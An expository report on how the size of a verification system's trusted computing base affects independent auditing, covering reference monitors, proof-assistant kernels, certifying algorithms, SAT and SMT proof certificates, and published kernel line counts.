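# How the size of the trusted part of a verification system affects independent auditing

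## What the trusted part of a verification system is

A verification system takes a claim, examines evidence for it and returns a verdict. The claim may be that a theorem follows from its axioms, that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that a student's essay answers the question set. Computer scientists use the term trusted computing base (TCB) for all the components whose failure could make a wrong verdict look right. "Trusted" here means relied upon, so a component can belong to the TCB even if it has many errors.

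TCBs vary widely in size and kind. In a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, a small core called the kernel accepts or rejects every step. In other systems, the verdict is a large language model's assessment of the work, so the TCB includes the whole model, with its billions of learned numbers. An outside auditor who had no part in the claim or the verdict can read a short program but not a model of that size. Much of this report is about what the auditor can do instead.

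### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

The idea comes from military computing in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and some of them would write their own programs. The danger was that a malicious user with legitimate access could subvert the operating system from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be impossible to tamper with or bypass this mechanism, and it must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely and know that they have done so.

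The monitor has to be small enough for somebody to establish that it works in all cases, because the system's security depends on it. Anderson concluded that if the monitor is too large for this, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635 mainframe, met none of the requirements for a reference monitor. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, but a program that needed input or output had to call the supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with that check switched off. Even if all of GCOS III is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for complete analysis, and teams of testers had already broken into it. Anderson drew a rule from the requirement for constant checking, and it matters well outside operating systems. Any program exempt from the check becomes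 part of the security apparatus, so it must also be tamper-proof and small.

ADEPT-50 was a time-sharing system for an IBM 360. According to Weissman's *Security Controls in the ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, its designers also set out to isolate the security mechanism from the rest of the system so that people could scrutinise it for correctness, completeness and reliability.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, named the preference for small designs "economy of mechanism" and added a reason for it. Most software faults show up in normal use, because something fails to work and somebody complains. But a fault that allows forbidden access stays hidden, because people don't attempt such access in normal use. Finding it takes line-by-line inspection, which succeeds only if the design is small and simple. The same holds for a program that checks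 claims. Honest users submit true claims with good evidence, so they wouldn't notice if the checker accepted everything.

The term "trusted computing base" (TCB) is central to the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which engineers call the Orange Book. The Orange Book first appeared on 15 August 1983, and the department adopted it with a few changes as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. It defines a TCB as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. Designers must draw the TCB's boundary so that nothing outside it has to be trusted to maintain protection. A TCB need not be small under this definition, since it may be a security kernel (the core that implements the reference monitor),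 a filter placed in front of the system, or the entire system.

The Department of Defense also loosened the demand for smallness. Anderson had asked for a mechanism "small enough" to analyse, but the department's standard requires one "of sufficiently simple organization and complexity". A count of lines is then a proxy for simplicity, which is harder to measure, though the department still warned that confidence becomes harder to reach as the code in the TCB grows. When builders add security to an existing design, the TCB spreads over much of the system, so extensive analysis becomes impractical and test results are the best evidence available. Because no test of something as complex as a computer can be exhaustive, the department confined such systems to its lower classes.

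### The parts of a verification system, in one example

A reference monitor decides whether a program may open a file. Similarly, a checker is a program that decides from the evidence whether to accept a claim, and Anderson's requirements for reference monitors apply to it with little change. No claim may be accepted without passing through the checker, whoever brings the claim must be unable to alter the checker, and people must be able to analyse it. Verification has one advantage over access control, which is that an outsider can repeat a check years later if the evidence survives, whereas by the time anyone investigates a wrongly opened file, its contents are no longer secret.

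The producer is the untrusted party that makes a claim and supplies the evidence for it. It might claim, for example, that 1,000,009 is composite, which means that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. To find a divisor, the producer might try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until it reaches the 62nd, 293, which divides the number exactly. It then gives the checker 293 as a witness, a piece of data with which the checker can confirm or refute the claim without repeating the search. The checker confirms that 293 lies strictly between 1 and 1,000,009, divides once, gets 3,413 with no remainder, and accepts the claim. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying 293 by 3,413 to get 1,000,009.

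| Part | In the example | Must an auditor trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement (the exact formal claim) | "1,000,009 has a divisor strictly between 1 and itself" | Yes; the auditor has to confirm that it expresses the intended claim |
| Producer | The program that found 293 | No |
| Evidence | The witness, 293 | No; the checker tests it |
| Checker | The range test and the division, with the machine that runs them | Yes |
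| Verdict | "Accepted" | Only as far as the checker and whatever reports its result |
| Record | A note of the statement, witness, checker version and verdict | Only for what the auditor does not check again |

The producer can be any size, and it can be secret or unreliable, because no error in its search can make a correct checker accept a false claim. It may have used a fast algorithm, a lucky guess or a language model. A language model that prints "293" for the checker to test is a producer and stays outside the TCB, but the same model is inside the TCB if it prints "looks composite" and somebody takes that as the verdict.

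The statement being checked is easier to overlook. No checker can determine whether the claim it receives is the one people care about. If somebody meant to ask about 1,000,003, which is prime, but mistyped it as 1,000,009, a flawless checker would accept 293 as a witness, and the reader would wrongly believe that 1,000,003 is composite. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* states the underlying point: "A trusted system must be trusted for something." The Department of Defense similarly acknowledged that correct enforcement of security depends both on the mechanisms in the TCB and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance.

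### Soundness, completeness and abstention

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. It is complete if it accepts every true claim that comes with proper evidence. The division checker has both properties because no prime has a divisor strictly between 1 and itself, and every composite number has at least one.

Its soundness depends on the range test, which looks like a formality. Without that test, a producer could offer 1 as a witness that 13 is composite, and the checker would accept it because 1 divides 13 exactly. A fault that lets a checker accept a false claim is called a soundness bug. Honest producers send valid divisors, so ordinary use would be slow to expose this bug, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave. Someone reading the checker's few lines would have a fair chance of noticing that the test was missing.

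If the producer sends 291 by mistake, the division leaves a remainder of 133 and the checker rejects it. The claim is still true, so the rejection shows that the evidence is wrong without settling whether the number is composite. Refuting a claim of this kind requires evidence that the number is prime. To show by trial division that 1,000,003 is prime, somebody has to check that none of the 168 primes below 1,000 divides it.

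A verification system therefore needs a way to abstain, that is, to report that the evidence is inconclusive. If it must always answer yes or no, it will sometimes give verdicts that the evidence doesn't support. Anderson insisted on this in 1972 for "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to test them. No team was known to have failed at the time, but if one did, the most anyone could conclude was that the system's security was unknown.

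People also tend to discover wrong refusals sooner than wrong acceptances. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults", under which a mechanism denies access unless it finds a positive reason to grant it. A mistake in such a mechanism tends to lock out someone entitled to access, who then complains. If a mechanism instead looks for reasons to refuse, a mistake tends to let people in and may go unnoticed. A checker that accepts claims only on positive evidence likewise tends to make errors that people notice. However, a checker that abstained on every claim would be perfectly sound but useless, so a low rate of false acceptance means little without the rate at which the checker accepts true claims.

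### Four questions for an outsider

Auditability is how far an outsider can read, re-run, replace and attribute each step that led to a verdict. For example, suppose two auditors are checking the claim that 1,000,009 is composite. One receives the witness 293 and the division checker. The other receives the opinion of a learned judge (a trained model whose opinion serves as the verdict) that the number "looks composite", which is correct.

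Trusted parts differ in how easily an outsider can read them. The division checker consists of a comparison and a division. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for open design partly because a sceptical user can examine a public mechanism and decide whether it is adequate. Publishing a model's weights technically makes the mechanism public, but an auditor who opens the file finds a very long list of numbers, with no line that states the rule for composite numbers. The model may output reasons along with its answer, but the auditor would also need evidence that those reasons produced the answer.

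An auditor can redo the division by hand in a minute, and will still be able to in fifty years. To repeat the model's judgement, the auditor needs the same version of the model with the same settings. The operator may have withdrawn that version, and even with it, a second run may give a different answer.

It also matters whether an outsider can replace the trusted part. Someone who distrusts the division program can write an independent checker, which is a second program written separately to check the same evidence, and run it on 293. If the two programs disagree, at least one has a fault, and doing the division by hand will expose it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a related reason for minimizing shared mechanisms. A mechanism that all users depend on has to satisfy every one of them, whereas a user who dislikes a library routine can replace it. An auditor who has a model's opinion can ask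 a second model, but if the two disagree, nothing in either opinion settles the matter, and the auditor has to look for a divisor.

The remaining question is who vouched for the result. The Department of Defense required trusted systems to keep audit records that trace each action affecting security to a responsible party, and to protect those records from alteration. A witness has less of an advantage over an opinion here, because a digital signature can tie a named signer to either one equally firmly. The number 293 doesn't identify its sender, but it proves the claim whoever sent it, so attribution hardly matters for the claim itself. Attribution does matter for the surrounding facts, such as who says that a particular version of the checker ran on a particular statement.

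The evidence has to test whether a smaller trusted part makes reading, re-running, replacing and attributing easier. The example favors this thesis because "composite" has an exact definition and every composite number has a short witness. Nobody has an exact definition of a well-argued essay, and until somebody supplies one, a short checker cannot check for it. A few hundred lines of dense logic may also be too hard for most readers to follow, and they may depend on a compiler and a processor that no auditor has examined.

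The small size of a trusted program also doesn't show which program actually ran. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post by a security engineer, discusses Dino Dai Zovi's argument that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, excess code in the trusted computing base (TCB) becomes that much more of a liability. The multiplier is a premise that the post doesn't support with measurements, and the engineer is building a product on these principles. The following objection doesn't depend on the multiplier or the product. An attacker who swaps a small trusted service for a small lookalike gains everything that an attack on a large one would have given, with less effort. An outsider therefore needs proof that the program under review is the one that produced the verdict.

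## How a small checker lets untrusted programs do the work

The checker confirmed that 1,000,009 is composite with one division, using a three-digit number as the witness. Mathematicians and engineers also want to verify far larger claims, such as a theorem with a 300-page proof or a guarantee that no input makes a program misbehave. The programs that find evidence for such claims are long and rely heavily on guesswork, but they too can stay outside the TCB if a small checker tests everything they produce. Builders of proof assistants found two ways to do this, and each gives an outside auditor something different.

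### Two designs for a proof assistant

Suppose somebody wants to prove C from three axioms: A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". The proof takes two steps, both using modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q". B follows from the first two axioms, and then C follows from B and the third.

In 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner had a proof assistant at Stanford called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), which kept the steps of each proof in memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that the laboratory's computer could address little more than 1 MB and that dozens of researchers shared it. Real proofs have a great many steps, so they easily filled the memory. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. He then needed another way to guarantee that every theorem in the system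 had been proved.

His solution was a protected data type. In ML, the programming language of Edinburgh LCF, every value has a type, such as number, text or theorem, and only the kernel can create values of type theorem. The kernel supplies the axioms as ready-made theorems, along with one function for each inference rule. The function for modus ponens takes two theorems, checks that one has the form "if P then Q" and that the other is exactly P, and returns the theorem Q. If the two don't fit, it fails. To prove C, a program calls this function twice. A program that tries to declare C a theorem directly fails ML's type check, so it never runs. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the practical conclusion from the preface to the 1979 book on Edinburgh LCF: "This security releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs".

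The kernel's rules are too fine-grained for people to apply one at a time, so users write tactics, which are programs that split a goal into easier subgoals. Each tactic also returns a function that is meant to rebuild the original goal from the proved subgoals, which it can do only by calling the kernel. Tactics can be as long and complex as users like because, as Paulson explains, a bad tactic wastes its user's time without threatening soundness. The rebuilding step either fails or produces a different theorem.

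The other design meets what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Here the system writes out a proof object, which is a complete record of the logical steps. For the example it might look like this:

1. A (axiom)
2. If A then B (axiom)
3. If B then C (axiom)
4. B (modus ponens from lines 1 and 2)
5. C (modus ponens from lines 4 and 3)

A checker compares lines 1 to 3 with the permitted axioms and confirms that lines 4 and 5 follow the pattern of the rule. A real proof object may take up many megabytes, but the checker can stay small because the logic has few rules. A system satisfies the criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs this way.

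The two designs apply the same rules to the same steps but leave different records. An LCF system leaves a theorem and the script of commands that led to it, and Paulson grants that a sceptic gets no certificate to check independently. The auditor has to install the same system, replay the script and trust the kernel. A system that meets the de Bruijn criterion produces a proof object that an auditor can check later with a different program, even one written by someone who distrusts the original system entirely. This helps because kernels, including Lean's, have had soundness bugs, and a separately written checker may not share them.

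Replaying a script has a further weakness, because the script is itself a program that runs alongside the kernel. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Adams examined HOL Light, an LCF-style system that mathematicians respect for its simple kernel. He found that its host language had features that let a proof script bypass the protected type. An auditor who had approved the kernel would still have to rule out such tricks throughout the scripts. For Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest packing of equal spheres, the scripts for the main text alone came to about 450,000 lines. A proof object stored as plain data avoids this problem because the checker doesn't run any of the producer's code.

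A system can have both an LCF-style kernel and proof objects that a separate program can replay, as Coq (now Rocq) does. For systems that normally discard their proofs, Adams proposes a modified version that records and exports each step so that a different system can replay the file. These recorded proofs can be very large. The main text of Flyspeck took about 1.3 billion primitive inference steps. A further 23,000 inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processing across roughly 600 separate sessions, and an auditor has to make sure that all of these fit together.

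Paulson prefers LCF and finds the devotion to proof objects a little smug. He argues that neither LCF nor proof objects would satisfy a mathematician who distrusts computers altogether, since an independent checker is still just code. He wants proof scripts that people can read, with the intermediate claims written out, partly because a readable proof can expose a wrong definition, which neither a kernel nor an independent checker would detect.

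### Algorithms that supply their own witness

Proof assistants deal with theorems, but ordinary programs can also justify their answers. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with every result, which lets a simple checker confirm the answer even if no one has proved the program correct. *Certifying Algorithms*, a 2011 survey by Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer, sets out the theory.

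Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. Two divisions confirm that 6 divides both numbers, but not that it is the largest number that does. If the program uses an extended version of Euclid's algorithm, it also returns the whole numbers −1 and 3, which satisfy 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The checker can therefore rule out every larger candidate by verifying this equation, without trying any of them.

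A yes-or-no question needs a witness for each answer. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a group of people can be split into two teams with no two rivals on the same team. The witness for "yes" is the two teams, and the witness for "no" is a ring of rivals with an odd number of people, such as five people who are each a rival of the next, with the fifth a rival of the first. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people. An auditor only has to accept that short argument to trust a "no". A harder theorem guarantees that every group that can't be split contains such a ring, but it only concerns completeness. If it were false, the algorithm would sometimes have no witness to offer, but the checker still wouldn't accept a wrong answer.

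In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee extended the idea to machine code from strangers. They called it proof-carrying code, and it works as follows:

1. The consumer, say an operating system, publishes a safety policy. It might allow a network filter to read the current packet and nothing else in memory.
2. The producer sends machine code together with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy.
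3. A program on the consumer's side, the verification condition generator, goes through the code and computes a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code is safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula, and the consumer then runs the code at full speed.

With proof-carrying code, the consumer checks the proof once, before the program runs, whereas Anderson's reference monitor had to check every access while a program ran. The consumer doesn't need to know who wrote the code or what compiler they used. If somebody alters the code in transit, either the proof check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy.

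Andrew Appel of Princeton pointed out a weakness in step 3. The generator is a sizeable program, and a mistake in it could lead the checker to approve a proof of the wrong formula. In Appel's "foundational" version of 2001, the producer has to prove safety directly from a logical definition of what each processor instruction does, so nobody has to trust a generator. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel and colleagues counted what still had to be trusted: the axioms of the logic, the definition of safety and the checker. The total was under 2,700 lines, about a tenth of the figure for other such systems. The producer has more work to do, however, because proofs that start from the instruction definitions are harder to construct.

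### A SAT refutation by hand

The largest witnesses in use come from SAT solvers. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. If a solution exists, the solver prints it, and anyone can check it by substituting the values into the formula. The solver has to give other evidence when there is no solution.

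Take four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Two variables have only four combinations of values, and each makes one clause false. Industrial formulas may have millions of variables, too many to try every combination, so solvers instead derive new clauses until they reach a contradiction. The derivation uses unit propagation, which means that if all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. In the LRAT (linear resolution asymmetric tautology) format, the proof has two steps. Philipp (2026) works through the same example in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*.

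| Step | Clause added | Hints | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | 1, 2 | Assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, and that leaves nothing true in clause 2. |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 | Assumes nothing. Clause 5 forces a to be true, clause 3 then forces b to be true, and that leaves nothing true in clause 4. |

In step 5, assuming a is false leads to a contradiction, so a must be true and the checker adds it as a clause. Step 6 derives the empty clause, which can't hold because it has no alternatives. The four original clauses therefore have no solution.

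Checking a step takes no judgement. For each hint, the checker looks up the clause, crosses out the alternatives already shown to be false and counts the rest. Every hint except the last must leave exactly one alternative, which the checker records as true, and the last must leave none. If the producer gives 1 and 3 as the hints for step 5, clause 1 still forces b to be true, but both alternatives in clause 3 remain, so the checker rejects the step.

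Step 5 is an example of reverse unit propagation (RUP), so called because the checker assumes the opposite of the new clause and propagates until it reaches a contradiction. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) gives a short history of the proof formats. The earliest certificates spelled out every logical step. RUP proofs then listed only the derived clauses, which left the checker to reconstruct the reasons. The DRAT format (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology) added deletion, which lets a solver mark clauses it no longer needs. GRIT and LRAT moved much of the checker's work back to the solver by having it supply the reasons as hints. In DRAT, the proof above is just "a" followed by the empty clause, and the checker has to search for the clauses that produce each contradiction. An LRAT checker doesn't have to search, so its code can be much simpler.

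DRAT and LRAT also permit clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't remove its last solution. For example, if a problem asks for some numbers to be split into two interchangeable groups, a solver may add a clause that puts a particular number in the first group. The formula doesn't imply this clause, but swapping the groups turns any solution that violates it into one that satisfies it. The soundness argument covers these steps too, because every addition keeps a solvable formula solvable and a deletion only removes a constraint. If the original formula had a solution, every later set of clauses would have one too. A set that contains the empty clause has no solution, so deriving the empty clause shows that the original formula had none.

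An LRAT checker is simple enough that people can prove it sound in a proof assistant. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write both a checker and its soundness proof, with no human review of either. The agents proved that if the checker accepts, the bytes of the input file encode a formula that has no solution. In the checker's first version, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, the specification that a human has to read is 26 lines long. An auditor can read those lines and let Isabelle check the rest, but must still trust the compiler and a few other tools.

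A simple checker without such a proof can still be wrong. In Philipp's tests, three established but unverified checkers each accepted a "proof" that a solvable formula had no solution. The faults lay in details, such as how one of them read numbers from a file. The verified checkers rejected every bad proof in the same tests. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, ran similar tests on a tool built around the verified LRAT checker that comes with Lean. He damaged a stored proof in ten ways and a streamed one in three, for example by cutting it short or changing a single hint, and Lean never produced a theorem.

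Even with a sound checker, an auditor has to examine the translation of the original problem into clauses and any clauses the certificate marks as trusted. A mistake in the translation produces a correct refutation of the wrong formula. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), the search program added clauses to stop the solver from finding the same solution twice. The solver hadn't derived those clauses and no checker could have, so the certificate marks them as trusted additions and the verifier accepts them without checking them. A "verified" result therefore depends on the search program having added them correctly.

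### Why a bare "unsatisfiable" is not enough

Engineers who verify software mostly use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which handle arithmetic and other data as well as true and false. A verification tool uses the solver to check whether any input makes the program go wrong. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the tool reports that the program is safe. Most tools accept this result without checking it, so the whole solver belongs to their trusted computing base (TCB).

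cvc5 is one of the leading SMT solvers. In early 2026 a team testing its own verification tool found that cvc5 could give the wrong answer to a very simple question, as TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* recounts. The question was whether 2x + y = 4 has a solution in arithmetic modulo a large prime. It plainly has one, since x = 0 and y = 4 will do, but one of cvc5's methods answered "unsatisfiable".

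The method treated y + 2x as a two-digit binary number, where y counts ones and x counts twos. Such a number is at most 3, so it can't equal 4. But this holds only if x and y are each 0 or 1, and nothing in the question required that. The program did test for this, but a few lines too late. The fix moved six lines of code, and the maintainers merged it on 27 February 2026. Until then, any tool that relied on this method could have reported a faulty program as safe. The programs were for zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove facts without revealing the data behind them, and some protect large sums of money.

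A false claim that a solution exists would have been easy to catch, because the solver has to print the solution and substituting its values shows whether it works. The "unsatisfiable" verdict came with no values to check. A proof of that verdict would have needed a step saying that x and y are each 0 or 1, and a checker would have rejected that step because nothing in the question supports it.

There have been other such errors. Philipp reports that z3, probably the most widely used SMT solver, returned "unsatisfiable" in its default configuration for a solvable problem about finite sets. clasp, which solves a related kind of logic program, also returned a wrong "unsatisfiable" and labelled a solution optimal when a better one existed. The maintainers of clasp fixed the faults within days of Philipp's report in November 2026. An auditor who has only a verdict from one of the affected versions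 can't tell whether such a fault affected it.

SMT proofs are harder to check than SAT proofs because they also have to justify facts about numbers and other data. In linear arithmetic, a solver can show that a set of inequalities is contradictory by supplying a multiplier for each one. Suppose it claims that 2x + y ≤ 5, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2 can't all hold, and supplies the multipliers 1, 2 and 1. The checker only has to multiply and add to confirm that doubling x ≥ 2 and adding y ≥ 2 gives 2x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts the first inequality.

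Philipp extended z3 to write out steps of this kind. Where z3 can't justify a step, it has to leave an explicit hole, and the checker always fails a hole that the conclusion depends on. The method certified all 3,726 queries that the program verifier Verus sent to z3 for 20 software packages. Checking took about as long as the original verification. The packages were Philipp's own, and he designed the format around the queries they produce, so the result doesn't estimate how much of other people's code the method would cover.

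A valid proof can also refute a different problem from the one the user posed. SMT input files let users add an assumption temporarily and withdraw it later. Philipp found that Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs, ignored the withdrawal, so it could answer "unsatisfiable" and supply a proof that relied on a withdrawn assumption. A verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof because it refuted the formula Sundance had written down. To catch the mistake, a checker has to read the user's original file itself and confirm that the proof uses only assumptions still in force.

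### What witnesses cost

The most visible drawback is storage. The standard example concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that it is possible to colour each number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but impossible once 7,825 is included.

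A computer can check a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in about a second. The proof that no valid colouring reaches 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes in DRAT format, and 14 terabytes after compression. Once the first colour choice is fixed, every valid colouring up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and 625 and 7,800 the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't take either colour. Most of the work is ruling out all the other colourings. The solver split the problem into a million cases and refuted each one, and a separate proof showed that the cases cover everything.

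Heule and colleagues adjusted the solver's constants by trial and error until the estimated running time fell from 300,000 CPU hours to 35,000. They call these values "magic" constants. An auditor can ignore them, along with everything else in the producer's search.

Checking the DRAT proof took about 16,000 CPU hours with an unverified checker. Later in 2016, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp checked the result again with a formally verified checker, in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*. They re-solved the million cases in 508 CPU days and converted the proofs into GRIT. Checking then took 2,608 CPU days, about five times as long as solving. The hints in the GRIT format increased the proof's size from 175 to 389 terabytes, but the checker never needed more than 67 MB of memory.

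Checking now takes much less computation than it did then. Some solvers write LRAT hints as they go, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. In *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026), a verified checker used less time and memory to check such proofs than the solver had used to find them, but another solver's proofs, which lacked hints, still took longer to check than to find. Philipp reports that his verified LRAT checker is as fast on one thread as the fastest unverified one, though he measured this on a single busy laptop. The table compares the two checks of the Pythagorean result with a case from 2026, in which Szeider confirmed a van der Waerden number. The claim is that any red and blue colouring of 1 to 312 contains three evenly spaced red numbers or eighteen evenly spaced blue ones.

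| Computation | Proof size | Solving, CPU hours | Checking, CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, Heule and colleagues | almost 200 TB | about 35,000 | about 16,000 (unverified checker) |
| The same cases, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues | 389 TB | about 12,200 | about 62,600, plus 20,900 to convert the proofs |
| Van der Waerden number, Szeider | 25.9 TB | 4,045 | 1,087 |

The machines and problems differed between rows, so only the ratio within each row means much. Checking took roughly half as long as solving in the first row, five times as long in the second, and about a quarter as long in the third.

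Szeider's method also avoids storing the proof. The checker reads it through a pipe while the solver is still running, and discards each clause once the solver marks it as no longer needed. On a 491-gigabyte proof, the checker held at most 0.2% of the clauses at any one time and used under 4 gigabytes of memory. In the largest run, on a problem about empty hexagons among points in the plane, it checked 174 terabytes of proofs for 312,418 cases without storing any of them. Szeider doesn't claim the combined theorem for that problem, because the run used an earlier version of the tool with a flaw in how its results fit together. Fixing this would require solving all the cases again.

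Streaming a proof to the checker involves the same trade-off that Milner made. The checker tests each step and then discards it, so a later auditor has the theorem but no proof to check. The auditor has to repeat the search for a proof, which takes several times as long as checking a saved one would have.

Keeping the evidence is also difficult. Heule and colleagues knew that nobody would download 200 terabytes, so they published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases. Anyone could use it to regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 CPU hours and then check them. Szeider found that by August 2026 the link to that archive was dead, though the project's web page was still up.

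Some claims seem to have no short witness, though one may exist. Trial division takes a huge number of divisions to prove a large number prime, but Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. Proof length also depends on the format. It is obvious that ten pigeons don't fit into nine holes with one pigeon per hole, yet the LRAT proof that Szeider used for this fact takes up 63 megabytes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refutations built only from the basic resolution rule grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, and RUP steps don't change that. Stephen Cook had already found short proofs that introduce new variables as abbreviations. DRAT allows such abbreviations, but a solver has to find useful ones, and most solvers rarely look for any.

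Better formats probably can't remove the problem entirely. If some format gave every unsatisfiable formula a proof that was short and quick to check, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most theorists expect they aren't. If they're right, some unsatisfiable formulas will have no proof of practical size in any given format. A checker has to leave those formulas undecided, however small and carefully verified it is.

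## Counting everything that has to be trusted

People who recommend a proof assistant often cite the size of its kernel. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose website includes the claim that its "minimal trusted kernel guarantees absolute correctness". To test that claim, an auditor has to know how large the kernel is and what else its results depend on.

### How large the kernels are

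HOL Light is the usual example of a tiny kernel. Thomas Hales, the mathematician who led the Flyspeck project, gave the kernel's size as 430 lines in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) and as about 400 in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014). Seven of those lines define what a type, a term and a theorem are.

Lean's kernel is much larger, though estimates of its size are rough. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) recalls telling people for years that Lean had a small core, until they began asking for a number. The mathematician Floris van Doorn estimated about 20,000 lines but warned that some of his details might be wrong. He believed that nobody had tried to make the kernel as small as possible, and that the border between it and the rest of Lean isn't sharp.

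| Program | Published size | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light kernel | 400 to 430 lines | Hales's counts |
| Appel's checker for proof-carrying code | under 2,700 lines | Includes the axioms and the definition of safety |
| nanoda, an independent checker for Lean | under 5,000 lines | Figure given in March 2026 by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect |
| Independent checkers for Lean in general | 6,000 to 8,000 lines | Van Doorn's estimate, including code that prints formulas |
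| Lean's own kernel | about 20,000 lines | Van Doorn's estimate |
| z3 and cvc5 | hundreds of thousands of lines each | Whole solvers, from *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) |

Metamath, a proof language with very few built-in rules, allows even smaller checkers. Carneiro, in *Simplest theorem prover*, points to a 1,919-state Turing machine (a computer reduced to a table of states) that searches for a contradiction in standard set theory and contains what is essentially a Metamath kernel. Most auditors would rather read 430 lines of HOL Light than that table. In everyday use, Metamath relies on having several checkers for protection. A contributor wrote on Hacker News that several verifiers written by different people check its main library at every proposed change, and that one run over more than 47,000 theorems took 6.35 seconds.

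The need for speed explains part of the difference in size. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares checkers for Lean, listed 36 entries in late November 2026. Its largest test is Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which is 5.9 GB as an export file (a proof written out as plain data). Lean's official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time to check it, another checker called nanoda took 16 minutes, and the fastest entry took 63 seconds. An entry written in TeX, a typesetting language, ran out of time. A checker that has to handle a library of this size needs shortcuts for common calculations, and somebody has to verify that each shortcut gives the same answer as the slow method.

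### What the counts leave out

*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), a paper about verifying the proof assistant Rocq within Rocq itself, distinguishes a "trusted theory base", the mathematical foundations, from the trusted code that implements them. The strongest guarantee would require verifying that the foundations are consistent, that the code implements them faithfully and that the compiler translates the code correctly. A kernel's line count covers only the code. The table lists the other layers a verdict may depend on.

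| Layer | What a fault there could do |
|---|---|
| Logic and axioms | Make every statement provable, including false ones |
| Parser | Turn the text that a person reads into a different formal statement |
| Export format | Change or lose part of a proof on its way to another checker |
| Compiler | Turn correct source code into a faulty checker |
| Runtime (the code that manages memory for a running program) | Corrupt the checker's data while it works |
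| Operating system and hardware | Run the checker incorrectly or misreport its result |
| Sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted code) | Let the producer's code tamper with the checker or the statement |
| Statement | Lead to a valid proof of something nobody meant to claim |

HOL Light's 430-line kernel depends on several of these layers. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), HOL Light's proof scripts are OCaml programs that run in the same session as the kernel, which is also written in OCaml. The auditor therefore has to trust OCaml too, including the features Adams warned about.

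Some teams have reduced the number of layers an auditor has to trust. *Developments in Formal Proofs* describes how researchers translated the OCaml source of HOL Light's kernel into logic and proved it correct in HOL Light itself. They had to add an axiom about very large infinite sets, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent system of this strength from proving its own consistency. HOL Zero and HOL4, two related proof assistants, later rechecked the proof. Hales concludes that this removes most practical doubts about the kernel. An auditor still has to trust the OCaml compiler, which turns the source into machine instructions.

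Proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026) draws on HOL Light proofs about cryptographic routines exactly as they ship to users. Like Appel's proofs, they rely on a formal description of the processor's instructions, which an auditor has to trust instead. This may be a good exchange, since many people can test one description of a processor against real chips, but the auditor still has that description to examine.

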